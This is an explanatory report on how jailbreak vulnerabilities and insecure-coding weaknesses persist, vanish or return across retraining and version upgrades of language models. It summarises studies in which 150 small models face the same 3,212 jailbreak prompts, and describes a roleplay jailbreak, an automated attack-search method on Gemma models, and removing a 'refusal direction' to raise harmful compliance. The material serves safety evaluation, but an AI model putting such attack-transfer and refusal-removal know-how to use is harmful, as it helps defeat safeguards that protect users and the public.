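In the earlier program, a = 100 and b = 0.1 per week. If α is 0.01, programmers add one new fault a week. After ten weeks, testers have found about 67 of 110 faults, and 43 remain, compared with 37 under the simpler model. In the long run, the number remaining settles at aα/b, or 10, because testers then find one fault a week and programmers create one a week. The number of new faults per fix therefore rises from 0.1 at the start, when testers find ten faults a week, to one in the long run. This means the linear model does not keep β constant, and an engineer who fits it assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that fixes get worse as testing goes on.

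The fitted rates can be tiny. Song and Chang (2014), in *Parameter Estimation and Prediction for NHPP Software Reliability Model*, used a related model in which the total number of faults grows exponentially, as ae^(αt). They estimated α at 0.00001 per week for a network-management system at AT&T. For a US Navy system, they estimated 0.00327, or about two and a half new faults in 25 weeks. The AT&T estimate is weak evidence that the programmers there made almost no new faults. It comes from ten weekly counts totalling 19 faults, and a slow increase in faults is hard to distinguish from a slightly larger number at the start. For the Navy data, allowing for new faults halved the squared error of the predictions for the last four weeks.

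A fault count also doesn't show how much each fault matters. *Reliability growth models* warns that a new fault may cause failures more often than the one the programmer repaired. The Littlewood–Verrall model of 1973 allows for this by letting each repair change the program's reliability by a random amount, which can be negative.

### Why a weight update has no known β

All the fault-introduction formulas assume that a programmer who changes a few dozen lines will occasionally break something nearby, at a modest rate that follows a smooth pattern. The average over many such fixes is then a reasonable forecast for a similar fix. Even within operating systems, the overall error rate would greatly underestimate the number of mistakes in a batch of concurrency fixes.

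β is hard to determine for a neural network because it depends on how testers group prompts into faults, and they have no source code to check the grouping against. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model against 200 jailbreak prompts, all 200 stop working, and the update creates 30 new faults. If each prompt revealed a separate fault, the developer removed 200 faults and added 30, so β is 0.15 and repeated updates would soon clear the backlog. If the 200 prompts came from five faults, β is 6, and each update leaves the model with more faults than it had. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far from its target, so the new faults may be unrelated to the old ones.

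The developer also has few updates to average over. Xiao and colleagues had 1,542 fixes, while a model may go through a handful of updates that differ in their data, purpose and amount of training. Five good updates in a row are weak evidence that the next will be good. If each update independently had a one in five chance of going badly wrong, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of the first five did. And if the sixth update uses reinforcement learning where the others used supervised fine-tuning, the first five may provide no evidence about it.

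A developer could gather the missing evidence by running fresh tests for new faults after every update, since old prompts mostly measure coverage. If the ratio of new faults to removed ones stayed roughly steady across updates of one kind, and correctly predicted the result of the next update before it was tested, the developer would be justified in using it for that kind of update. The continuity between updates would lie in the developer's process. The operating-system records give this idea some support for small code fixes, where maintainers make errors often enough to measure. They also show that a fix can pass the test that prompted it and leave the fault in place, which is a reason not to rely on a single input, or a single prompt for a language model.

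## 150 small models trained alike: which jailbreaks survive a new training run

Researchers can find out which failures separately trained copies of a model share by training it several times and attacking every copy with the same prompts. Comparing the copies' weights doesn't reveal this. Chang and colleagues, at Cerulean Labs and two Taiwanese universities, ran this experiment with 150 small language models and released the results in October 2026. It tests whether a model's faults survive retraining more directly than any earlier experiment.

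### How the experiment separates a training run from its data

Pretraining starts from random weights and goes through the training text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection built from 25 data recipes. Each recipe is a body of text with its own filtering and mixing, and DataDecide has three pretraining runs per recipe that differ only in their seed. Each model has 1 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, or word fragments.

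The researchers gave all 75 base models the same post-training, including 110,800 examples of safety data. They post-trained each base model twice, using different seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Any two of these models share a pretraining run, only a data recipe, or neither. If the data determined a model's faults, a new model trained on the same data would break on the same prompts as the old one.

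Each of the 3,212 test prompts wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak. Of these, 2,000 come from the WildJailbreak collection. The other 1,212 come from the HarmBench benchmark and combine 300 requests with 91 attack templates, which are reusable texts that an attacker can insert any request into. The researchers removed prompts that overlapped heavily with the post-training data.

Every model answered every prompt 20 times, giving almost 10 million responses. Another AI model, WildGuard, classified each response as a refusal or not. A prompt's failure rate on a model is the share of coherent responses that were not refusals.

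The usual way to compare two models is to measure the correlation between their failure rates across the prompts, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. But 20 responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. A prompt that works half the time might work 8 times in one batch of 20 and 12 times in the next, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1.

To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's responses into two halves and used the match between the halves to estimate how well the model agrees with itself. This quantity is the model's reliability, ρ. They then divided the correlation r between models A and B by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

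corrected r = r / √(ρ_A · ρ_B)

For the models built on the main data recipe, reliability was about 0.945. Correcting for sampling noise raises the correlation between two models from the same pretraining run from 0.930 to 0.984, and between two models from different runs from 0.767 to 0.811. Sampling noise therefore explains nearly all of the disagreement within a run, but only a small part of the disagreement between runs.

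### What carried over to a new run

| | Same pretraining run | New run, same data | New run, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of failure rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts that work at least 90% of the time on one model and also do so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Best attack template is the same on both | 67% | 27% | not reported |
| A template's lead of 10 to 20 percentage points over another reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

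Retraining on the same data had almost as much effect on which jailbreaks worked as switching to different data. The three correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run, but it mattered less.

A model's pattern of failures is specific enough to identify the run that produced it. The researchers compared one model's failure rates with those of models from all 75 runs, and the closest match came from the right run every time. With only 50 random prompts, they still found the right run 98 percent of the time. They identified the data recipe of a held-back run in only 24 of 50 cases, though guessing would have given about two.

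Still, 0.811 is a lot of agreement. The published figures imply that about 22 percent of the prompts work at least 90 percent of the time on a typical model. If two models' failures were unrelated, about the same share of one model's reliable jailbreaks would be reliable on the other. In a new run on the same data, 60.9 percent are still reliable, so a tester who starts with the old list does much better than one who picks prompts at random.

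The result for the best template is also less drastic than it looks, because several of the 91 templates may be close to the top, and one that loses first place can still work well.

### Why a replayed jailbreak looks partly fixed

Replay is biased because testers only replay attacks that worked. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 10 percent chance of working on any attempt. About 100 will work. If the team tries those 100 again on the same model, about 10 will work. A developer who had installed an ineffective update between the two rounds might conclude that it had fixed 90 percent of the problem.

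In general, if p is a prompt's chance of working, the prompts that worked once will work again on an unchanged model at a rate of

(average of p²) / (average of p)

where both averages cover all the prompts that the team tried. If half of the 1,000 prompts work 90 percent of the time and half work 10 percent of the time, about 500 work on the first attempt and 410 of those work again. The apparent improvement of 18 percent is due to chance.

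Repeating each prompt 20 times reduces this problem but does not remove it. A prompt that truly works 90 percent of the time will succeed at least 18 times out of 20 in only about 68 percent of batches. This helps explain why only 75.0 percent of reliable jailbreaks carried over between models from the same run, even though those models agreed almost perfectly. Most of the prompts that dropped out fell just below the 90 percent threshold. In 240,825 comparisons between models from the same run, only one prompt worked at least 90 percent of the time on one model and at most 10 percent on the other.

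The 75.0 percent is therefore the right baseline for the 60.9 percent. Of 100 reliable jailbreaks, about 39 no longer meet the standard on a new run, but 25 would have dropped out even if the developer had only reshuffled the post-training examples. The new run accounts for the other 14.

The number of reliable jailbreaks does not fall either. The comparison works the same way in both directions, so for every 39 prompts that stop being reliable, about 39 others in the test set become reliable on average. A developer who retested only the original 100 would count 61 reliable jailbreaks and miss the replacements.

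Chang and colleagues also made a measurement that avoided the selection effect. They used half of a model's responses to choose its most effective tenth of prompts and the other half to measure how well those prompts worked, so that prompts chosen by luck would not inflate the result. On these prompts, another model from the same run failed 99.4 percent as often as the original. The figure was 93.1 percent for a new run on the same data and 91.9 percent for one on different data.

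Developers can apply the same remedy by rerunning each finding on both the old and new checkpoints. If 82 of 100 findings work again on the old checkpoint and 60 work on the new one, the best estimate is that the update stopped 22 of them and that the other 18 had worked the first time by luck.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

These results might mean only that changing the seed changes the faults, in which case a developer could preserve the faults by keeping the seed. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Each run took about four days on eight graphics processors.

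Models from the reruns correlated at 0.844 with models from the original run and with those from other reruns. That is slightly above the 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds, and far below the 0.985 for models from the same run. Graphics processors can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding. In a separate test, models that started from identical weights differed after a single training step. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94 percent as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed.

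So even repeating the exact training recipe, down to the random seed, doesn't reproduce the faults. Reproducing them requires the trained weights themselves. In conventional software, the source code is normally enough, because compiling it again gives a program with the same bugs.

### Why separate runs still agree

Much of the agreement between runs arises because some templates are strong and some requests are easy on almost any model. Chang and colleagues estimated both effects for each model and subtracted them from the failure rates on the HarmBench prompts. The remainder measures the effect of combining a particular template with a particular request. For this remainder, the correlation between runs on the same data fell to 0.421, while models from the same run still correlated at 0.946. The general strength of an attack therefore mostly survives a new run, but many of the effects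 specific to one template and request do not.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* gives a possible reason. In its experiments on 20 openly available models and 33 attacks, jailbreaks transferred better between models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways internally. Making models more similar by training them on harmless material increased transfer. Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than ones written in cipher, which probably depend on quirks of a single model. The models in the 150-model experiment share an architecture and most of their post-training, so they probably have a good deal in common.

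Some direct evidence suggests that the runs learned similar ways of refusing but stored them differently. Earlier research had found that refusal depends heavily on one pattern in a model's internal activity, known as the refusal direction. When Chang and colleagues removed this pattern from twelve of their models, compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 26 to 94 percent on average. Removing another run's refusal direction had almost no effect until they rotated it to match the target model's internal layout. It then had, on average, about 90 percent of the effect of removing the model's own.

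The researchers then replaced the strength of each prompt along one model's refusal direction with the value from a different run. Models from separate runs agree less than models from the same run, and changing this one number per prompt closed about half of that gap. The test covered only one data recipe, but it suggests that many of the differences between runs have a common cause and that counting each prompt as a separate fault would therefore be a mistake.

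### How often a model fails and where it fails

Two models can each fail on 300 of 1,000 prompts but share only 200 of those failures. A growth model requires the faults themselves to persist, and a stable failure rate doesn't show that they have.

The data recipe had more influence on how often a model failed than on where it failed. It accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the models' average failure rates, compared with 32 percent for the pretraining run and 19 percent for the post-training seed. These shares are very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 70 percent for the recipe. They also depend on the judge. When Chang and colleagues used Qwen3Guard instead, the recipe's share fell to 23 percent and the pretraining run's rose to 49 percent. Both appear to matter, but the estimates are too uncertain to rank them.

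The average rate from a single model is also a poor guide. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4 percent of the time. A single model's average typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. Using three pretraining runs reduced the error to 2 points.

The judge's mistakes affect the rates more than the correlations. Two authors labelled a sample of responses by hand and found that the judge, WildGuard, often misclassified refusals as compliance. It labelled 55 percent of the sampled responses from the 150-model grid as failures, compared with 30 percent by hand. Correcting for this lowers the average failure rate across all the models from 53 to 28 percent. A "reliable jailbreak" in this experiment is therefore one that WildGuard consistently labels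 as successful, and some of those successes may be misclassified refusals.

Such errors could also create false agreement, because two models from the same run give nearly identical answers and the judge may misread both in the same way. To check this, two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models. The gap between the same-run and different-run correlations was 0.156 with their labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 with WildGuard's, so the effect is probably real, but the judge may have exaggerated it. One labeller had registered the prediction that the gap would exist, but neither knew which model had written each response, and the gap appears in each labeller's results separately.

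### What happened when the safety data changed

Models from the same run agreed almost perfectly when their post-training differed only in the order of its examples, but real updates change much more. In a harder test, described in an appendix, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public sources and kept the rest of the post-training the same. They predicted that two models from the same run would still correlate above 0.811, the figure for separate runs with identical safety data, but the correlation was 0.558.

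The table shows the corrected correlations for the main data recipe. All the models share their pretraining data, and the rows that share safety data use the original set.

| What the two models share | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.985 |
| Safety data only | 0.854 | 0.773 | 0.814 |
| Pretraining run only | 0.390 | 0.821 | 0.558 |
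| Neither | 0.339 | 0.684 | 0.470 |

Across all the prompts, sharing safety data mattered more than sharing a run, but the difference comes almost entirely from the WildJailbreak prompts. The original safety data included about 50,000 WildJailbreak training examples, which the replacement data left out. On the HarmBench prompts, sharing a run mattered slightly more than sharing safety data.

New safety training may therefore change which attacks succeed mainly among those that resemble the examples it adds or removes. If so, training against known attacks affects those attacks the most, and unknown attacks of other kinds could survive at a much higher rate than a replay of the known ones suggests. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers split the prompts by source only after seeing the results, and they tested only one replacement dataset on three base models.

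The fingerprint also faded. With all the prompts, the researchers still matched each of the 12 models they tested to its pretraining run, but by very small margins. With 50 prompts, they succeeded only 14 percent of the time, down from 98 percent. They therefore limit their claim about pretraining runs to cases where the post-training stays fixed.

### Whether the pretraining run is the right unit

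It can be hard to tell whether two models come from the same run. To check their methods, Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce an official assistant built on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They began with the weights named in its documentation, but their version correlated with Ai2's at only 0.811, compared with 0.933 between two of their own versions (neither figure corrected for noise). Ai2 had started from a different branch, saved late in pretraining. When Chang's team switched to that branch, the correlation with Ai2's version rose to 0.949.

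In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro took one partly trained model and continued its pretraining in several branches, on web pages, mathematics, safety material and other text. Each branch received 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of the training up to that point. According to Chang and colleagues, the branches refused alike after supervised fine-tuning, but differently after the same further post-training. Two versions with a common ancestor can therefore respond differently to the same safety update even after very little separate pretraining, so a developer would need to know where in pretraining they separated.

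The largest uncertainty is whether these results hold for larger models. The biggest models in the experiment have 1 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models. The researchers predicted that the gap between same-run and different-run correlations would shrink as models grew. The gap was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, which is too irregular to extrapolate. Testing larger models takes a lot of computing, since a single run at 7 billion weights needs about 15,000 hours of processor time and the comparison requires several runs.

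For now, the evidence supports the pretraining run as a unit of continuity only when the safety training also stays nearly the same. A developer who makes a minor post-training change to an existing base model has good reason to keep counting old findings. This doesn't hold for a new base model, even one trained with the same data and code, which undermines the training recipe as a unit. The success of individual prompts and attack methods carries over between runs more than chance would predict, and methods seem no more stable than prompts. The ranking of the 91 templates correlated at 0.741 between runs on the same data, close to the 0.773 for individual HarmBench prompts. Testers can still use old findings to decide where to look first in a new model, but they can't subtract them from an estimate of how many faults it has.

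## Upgrades of 32 code-writing models: weaknesses that persist, vanish and return

A developer may change a model's training data, size and training method all at once between commercial releases. Outsiders rarely know exactly what changed, but they can give both versions the same test and compare the results item by item. Programming tasks suit this comparison because a computer can run each program the model writes, check that it works and then test it with attacks.

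### Four outcomes for each test item

When a new version of a model replaces an old one, each test item has one of four outcomes: both versions pass it, both fail it, only the new version passes it, or only the old version passes it. Researchers call the last outcome a negative flip.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares Google's open models Gemma 1.1 and Gemma 2 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Gemma 1.1 solved 67 tasks. Gemma 2 failed 17 of those, even though its overall accuracy was 18.3 percentage points higher. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

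| | Gemma 2 passes | Gemma 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 passes | 50 (pass–pass) | 17 (newly broken) | 67 |
| Gemma 1.1 fails | 47 (fixed) | 50 (fail–fail) | 97 |
| Total | 97 | 67 | 164 |

The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the fixed and the newly broken tasks:

(47 − 17) / 164 = 18.3%

An upgrade that fixed 30 tasks and broke none would give the same figure.

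The negative flip rate is the number of items that the old version passed and the new version fails, divided either by all items or by only those the old version passed. Here 17 items flipped, which is 10.4 percent of all 164 items and 25.4 percent of the 67 that the old version passed.

As with the 150 small models, replaying only the old failures would make the upgrade look better than it is. Gemma 2 still fails 50 of the 97 tasks that Gemma 1.1 failed, so the replay would show a 48 percent drop in failures. The total number of failures fell by only 31 percent, from 97 to 67.

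### From image classifiers to language models

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon, 2020) defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers. It compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both labelled 78.3 percent of the images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4 percent of them. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore cause new errors on about 5 percent of the images without changing the accuracy.

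Yan and colleagues also proposed a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate over all items by the rate we would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated. That expected rate is the old version's accuracy times the new version's error rate. For the Gemma models, both figures are 40.9%, so the expected rate is 16.7%, or about 27 tasks. The actual number is 17, which gives a relative rate of 0.62. When they trained a small image classifier twice on the same data, the relative rate was about 0.30. Gemma 2's failures therefore overlap with Gemma 1.1's more than chance would produce, but considerably less than the two classifiers' failures overlapped.

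Xie and colleagues extended the measure to language processing in 2021. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied it to several generations of small language models, each fine-tuned in the same way for the same tasks. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 24.5 to 33.1 percent, but 8.5 percent of the problems went from solved to unsolved, about a third of those Llama 1 had solved. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy barely changed, from 72.7 to 72.9 percent, while 10.3 percent of the answers went from right to wrong.

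The choice of definition matters most when the old version was weak. Phi 1, a small Microsoft model, solved only 3.4 percent of the mathematics problems. Its successor failed on more than half of the problems Phi 1 had solved, but these were just 2.0 percent of all the problems.

Developers can deliberately preserve some of the old behaviour. Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights to follow the old model's predictions wherever the new model was wrong. This reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent when the two models were about equally accurate, but by much less when the new one was far better.

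### Why nobody can tell in advance which items will break

Sheng and Lu studied six upgrades of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They treat the upgrade from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the newer model was so much stronger. In the other five, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 HumanEval tasks, and the new ones failed 10 to 17 of these, or 10 to 25 percent, although accuracy rose every time. The most extreme result was on a mathematics test, where one release of Mistral failed 248 of the 449 problems the previous release had solved, even though its overall accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

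These counts come from one answer per item, with each model always choosing its most likely next word. This removes random sampling, but when two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the weights can change which one the model gives. Some of the flips are therefore probably the same run-to-run variation found between identically trained models.

A developer who could predict the flips would know which old passes to check again. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how far the upgrade had shifted word probabilities. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while shifts in probability helped more often on code and harder mathematics. No signal was best for every task or every upgrade.

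The broken items were also not simply ones that the old model had barely solved. On HumanEval, using the old model's confidence to predict which tasks would break was close to guessing. Sheng and Lu ran three trials in which they sent the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model, and only one produced a clear gain, of 1.8 points. For now, a developer who wants to know which tasks the new model still passes has to rerun all the ones the old model passed.

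### Working code and secure code in 32 models

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tracked the kinds of mistake made by 32 models from seven families, which pass/fail results on programming tasks don't show. Two families are proprietary (Google and OpenAI), and five have published weights (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). The study covered three successive versions from each family, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as smaller, cheaper models from some families.

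The 119 tasks came from a benchmark introduced in *CWEval* (2025). They span five programming languages and cover 31 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of security mistakes. Each task is to write one function that involves a security risk, but the instructions don't mention security. One test checks that the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to exploit the weakness. The study tested 100 programs per task from each of the 32 models, or 380,800 programs in total.

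Santos de Moura and colleagues measured the gap between working code and secure code. If 80 of 100 programs work and 60 of those also resist the attack, the gap is 20 percentage points. The conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working programs that are insecure, is then 20/80, or 25 percent.

The table shows how much each family's gap changed since its first version. A minus sign means the gap narrowed, and an asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

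| Family (largest models) | Middle version, in points | Newest version, in points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | −1.1* | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | +1.0* | −5.6 |
| Qwen | +0.5* | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | −1.4* | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | +0.5* | −3.7 |
| Google | −6.5 | −2.7* |

No family closed the gap. Among the newest large models, it ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

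Google's result shows how a gain in capability can hide a gain in security. Its newer model wrote working programs 94 percent of the time, up from 69 percent for the older one. The published figures imply that the insecure share of those working programs fell from about 44 to about 30 percent. But only working programs count towards the gap, and the newer model wrote far more of them, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

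The researchers also estimated how often a model produces at least one secure, working program in 50 attempts. If one program in 100 is secure, a random 50 of them will include it half the time, and if five are secure, the 50 will include at least one 97 percent of the time. A model therefore scores badly on this measure only if it almost never produces a secure solution. By this measure, the gap for the middle versions of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot widened by 7.4, 4.2 and 3.6 points. On some tasks these models had apparently stopped producing secure solutions altogether, though the newest versions recovered.

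Some of the improvement may not be real. The benchmark is older than most of the models, so its tasks may have entered their training data. That would inflate the newer versions' scores, but it can't explain why they still fail or why they fail in new ways.

### Which weaknesses stay and which return

Log injection barely changed in any model family. It occurs when a program writes a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. HTTP response splitting is a similar mistake in the headers that a web server sends. Nearly every working program had these weaknesses, in all five languages and in every version. The only exception was response splitting in OpenAI's models. GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs, but the next version lost part of that gain. A single step that removes the line breaks fixes either weakness.

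Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a program contact an address the attacker chooses, became less common in every model family. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code on a web page, disappeared from OpenAI's largest model but stayed at the maximum in Qwen's models and got worse in Moonshot's.

A few weaknesses came back. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing programs that execute a user's input as code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started again. Qwen 3 Coder was clearly worse than the other large Qwen models on six of the 16 most troublesome weakness types, and its successor recovered on all six. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, was less secure than its predecessor on most of the 16.

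The newest proprietary models also made mistakes that earlier ones had rarely or never made. GPT-4o never produced an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory beyond the data it should use, but OpenAI's newest models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced almost no integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of them among the newest models.

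Santos de Moura and colleagues traced one new weakness to its cause in the code. For a task that involves searching text, earlier models wrote a plain search. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treats the user's search term as a regular expression, a notation for describing text patterns. This more ambitious solution makes the program more flexible, but it also lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes an extremely long time to process.

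### What an earlier study of GPT, Claude and Llama found

In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026) had already run the same benchmark on four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They generated ten programs per task, for a total of 14,280. They measured the percentage of working programs that were insecure, and their GPT results include nearly every pattern in the later study.

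| Weakness | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log injection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| HTTP response splitting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Cross-site scripting | 100 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Server-side request forgery | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integer overflow | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |

Claude Sonnet's rate of out-of-bounds reads also rose from 0 to 100 percent, while Llama's stayed at 0. Cannavale and colleagues attribute the rise to newer models attempting more sophisticated low-level code, an explanation that would fit the regular-expression case.

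The jumps between 0 and 100 call for some caution because several weakness types were tested with only one or two tasks, so a row in this table may reflect what the models do with a single prompt. The evidence for log injection is stronger because it appeared in all five languages. The two studies use the same 119 tasks, so their agreement shows that the results are repeatable, but not that they would hold on other tasks.

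The studies disagree about open models. Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, and concluded that open models were stagnating. They summarized the improvement in the proprietary models as about 5 points, but that is roughly the improvement from the first upgrade alone. By the last version, the gap had narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude. In the later study, all five open families improved, and the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost as wide a gap as Llama 4, so Llama was evidently not representative of open models in general.

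### How a change of format made GPT-4 look worse

The number of flips also depends on which items a test contains and how strictly they are marked. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the paper's first release, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising 500 prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, which means the June version failed at least 476 items that the March version had passed.

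Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Tested only on composite numbers, the same change would have looked like a great improvement. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but saw no evidence that it had lost an ability.

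Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor probably got a different result because they had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and the March version could recognise numbers ending in 0 or 5 as composite. It also wrote out its reasoning when asked, whereas the June version usually just answered. Hundreds of answers flipped, mostly because GPT-4's default answer changed. It did get worse at this task, but much less than the first result suggested.

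The dispute over code was about how to score it. Of 50 programming problems, the March version produced code that ran unedited for 26, and the June version for only 5, because it had added formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the score rose from 26 in March to 35 in June. Both results are correct. The June version would have broken software that ran the output directly, but a person reading it would have seen better code. The opposite happened in a question-answering program, where GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent. In one of its failures, the March version gave the right answer in a format the program couldn't read.

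Smaller changes in a score can also hide flips. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. Some of those changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another, so the share of questions that went from right to wrong could be anywhere from 4.2 to 8.2 percent.

Chen and colleagues also reran a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. Across 100 sensitive questions, its success rate fell from 78 to 31 percent on GPT-4 but only from 100 to 96 percent on GPT-3.5. The attack was public and popular, so OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against it specifically.

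In these tests, at least, the two versions had separate names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Whether a class of weakness is a better unit than a prompt

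A tester who knows that a model writes insecure logs can predict that its successor will too, even on untried prompts and in other programming languages. No single prompt supports so broad a prediction, so a class of weakness is more useful than an individual prompt for deciding where to look.

Log injection in Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reason to expect it in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is an equally good reason to expect it in an unrelated DeepSeek model, because the likely causes are common to the whole field. Much of the public code that models learn from probably allows log injection, and the benchmark's instructions include no request for security. Cross-site scripting is better evidence of continuity within a family, because it persisted in Qwen's models but disappeared from OpenAI's largest model. The absence of out-of-bounds reads in the old version was a misleading guide to the new one.

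Classes are also of little use for estimating undiscovered faults. The catalogue was compiled for ordinary software, so a tester knows all its classes before testing starts. The tester doesn't know how many situations trigger each weakness in a given model. A new model might also have a weakness that the catalogue omits.

Most importantly, a weakness class doesn't identify the cause, only the result, such as a log that an attacker can forge. One version of a model may never have learned to remove line breaks, while its successor may be able to but do so only when asked. Both would score 100 percent, but a repair that worked on one might not work on the other.

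The cause may even lie outside the model. When programs had to check a digital signature, 73 percent of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4 percent of the working Python programs. Python's standard tool for checking signatures does not run unless the programmer names an algorithm, whereas the Go programs accepted a whole family of algorithms, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the models had learned to be more careful in Python. In another task, most Python programs used an unsafe function because the prompt had supplied it. Such a weakness could persist through any number of retrained models if the prompt and the tools stayed the same, and a change of tools could remove it without retraining.

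Researchers could look for a common cause by changing the prompt in the same way for both versions of a model. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with prompts that ask for secure code. If that instruction prevented log injection in one version but not in the next, the causes would probably differ. If both versions responded the same way, that would be weaker evidence of a common cause, since one instruction can have the same effect on weaknesses with different causes. Stronger evidence would have to come from the models' internals, as it did when researchers transferred the refusal direction between separately trained models.

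The upgrades therefore support using classes of weakness to guide testing, but not counting them. They are evidence against relying on a single prompt, because an upgrade that raises the average score can leave a model failing a tenth to a quarter of the programming tasks its predecessor solved. They are also evidence against relying on the developer's process. OpenAI narrowed its gap more than any other company in the 32-model study, but its newest models still introduced a memory error that its first ones had never made.

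## Attacks replayed across four generations of Gemma

Attackers search for new attacks whenever a new model comes out, so replaying old attacks and searching for new ones can give very different results for the same upgrade. Mitra (2026) did both on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models, in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. Mitra corrected the study in November 2026 after changing the definition of a successful attack. The correction lowered the measured rate at which attacks carried over between generations by a factor of 6 to 16.

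### How the search and the replay worked

The search begins with 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. It varies them, keeps the variations that work best and builds on those. To avoid filling up with near-copies of one good attack, Mitra's method sorts attacks into a grid by general approach, text encoding and kind of harm, and keeps only the best attack in each cell. The resulting archive holds up to 36 attacks for each kind of harm. Each run tried about 10,000 candidates.

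The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small language model, judged every reply. An attack succeeds if the judge labels the reply as harmful and not a refusal, and the success rate is the share of attacks in the archive that succeed. Many attacks in an archive fail but are kept because the search found nothing better for their cells.

Mitra ran the search three times on each generation with different random seeds, which produced 12 archives, and then ran every archive on the other three generations. The models always output the most likely next word, so random variation in sampling, which can make a replayed attack look partly fixed, had little effect on the results.

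### Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Success rate, average of three runs | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation between runs, in points | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Success rate of the unmodified requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Replies that were not refusals | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
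| Success rate for cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
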